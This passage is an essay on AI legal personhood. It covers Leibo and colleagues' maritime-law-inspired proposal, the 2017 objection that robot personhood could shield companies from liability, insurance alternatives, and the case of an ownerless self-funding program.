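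In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) revive the idea of AI personhood in a more limited form. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A society could allow lawsuits against an AI system, for example, without giving the system a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for harm it caused. This rule exists because the ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, not because anyone thinks the ship did wrong.

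Bryson, who regards robots as artefacts, made the main objection in 2017 with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They argued that people could use artificial legal persons to escape liability. A company could register each robot as a separate legal person that owned nothing but itself. If a $20,000 robot like NEO caused $400,000 of injuries, the victim could sell it and recover at most 5% of the loss, while the company kept the profits from its other robots. Arresting a ship works better because the ship is valuable and its owner usually wants it back.

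If a learning robot were a legal person but couldn't pay for the harm it did, lawmakers could require it to carry insurance or make its maker pay the rest. But they can require owners or makers to carry insurance without making the robot a legal person, as they already do for cars. Legal personhood also wouldn't give victims anyone to punish, since taking money from a robot doesn't hurt it.

The proposal makes more sense where no owner exists. Leibo and colleagues imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then causes harm, seizing its funds may be the only way to compensate anyone. A household robot is unlikely to end up in this position, because it needs electricity, repairs and a place to operate, and a court can usually identify who provides them.
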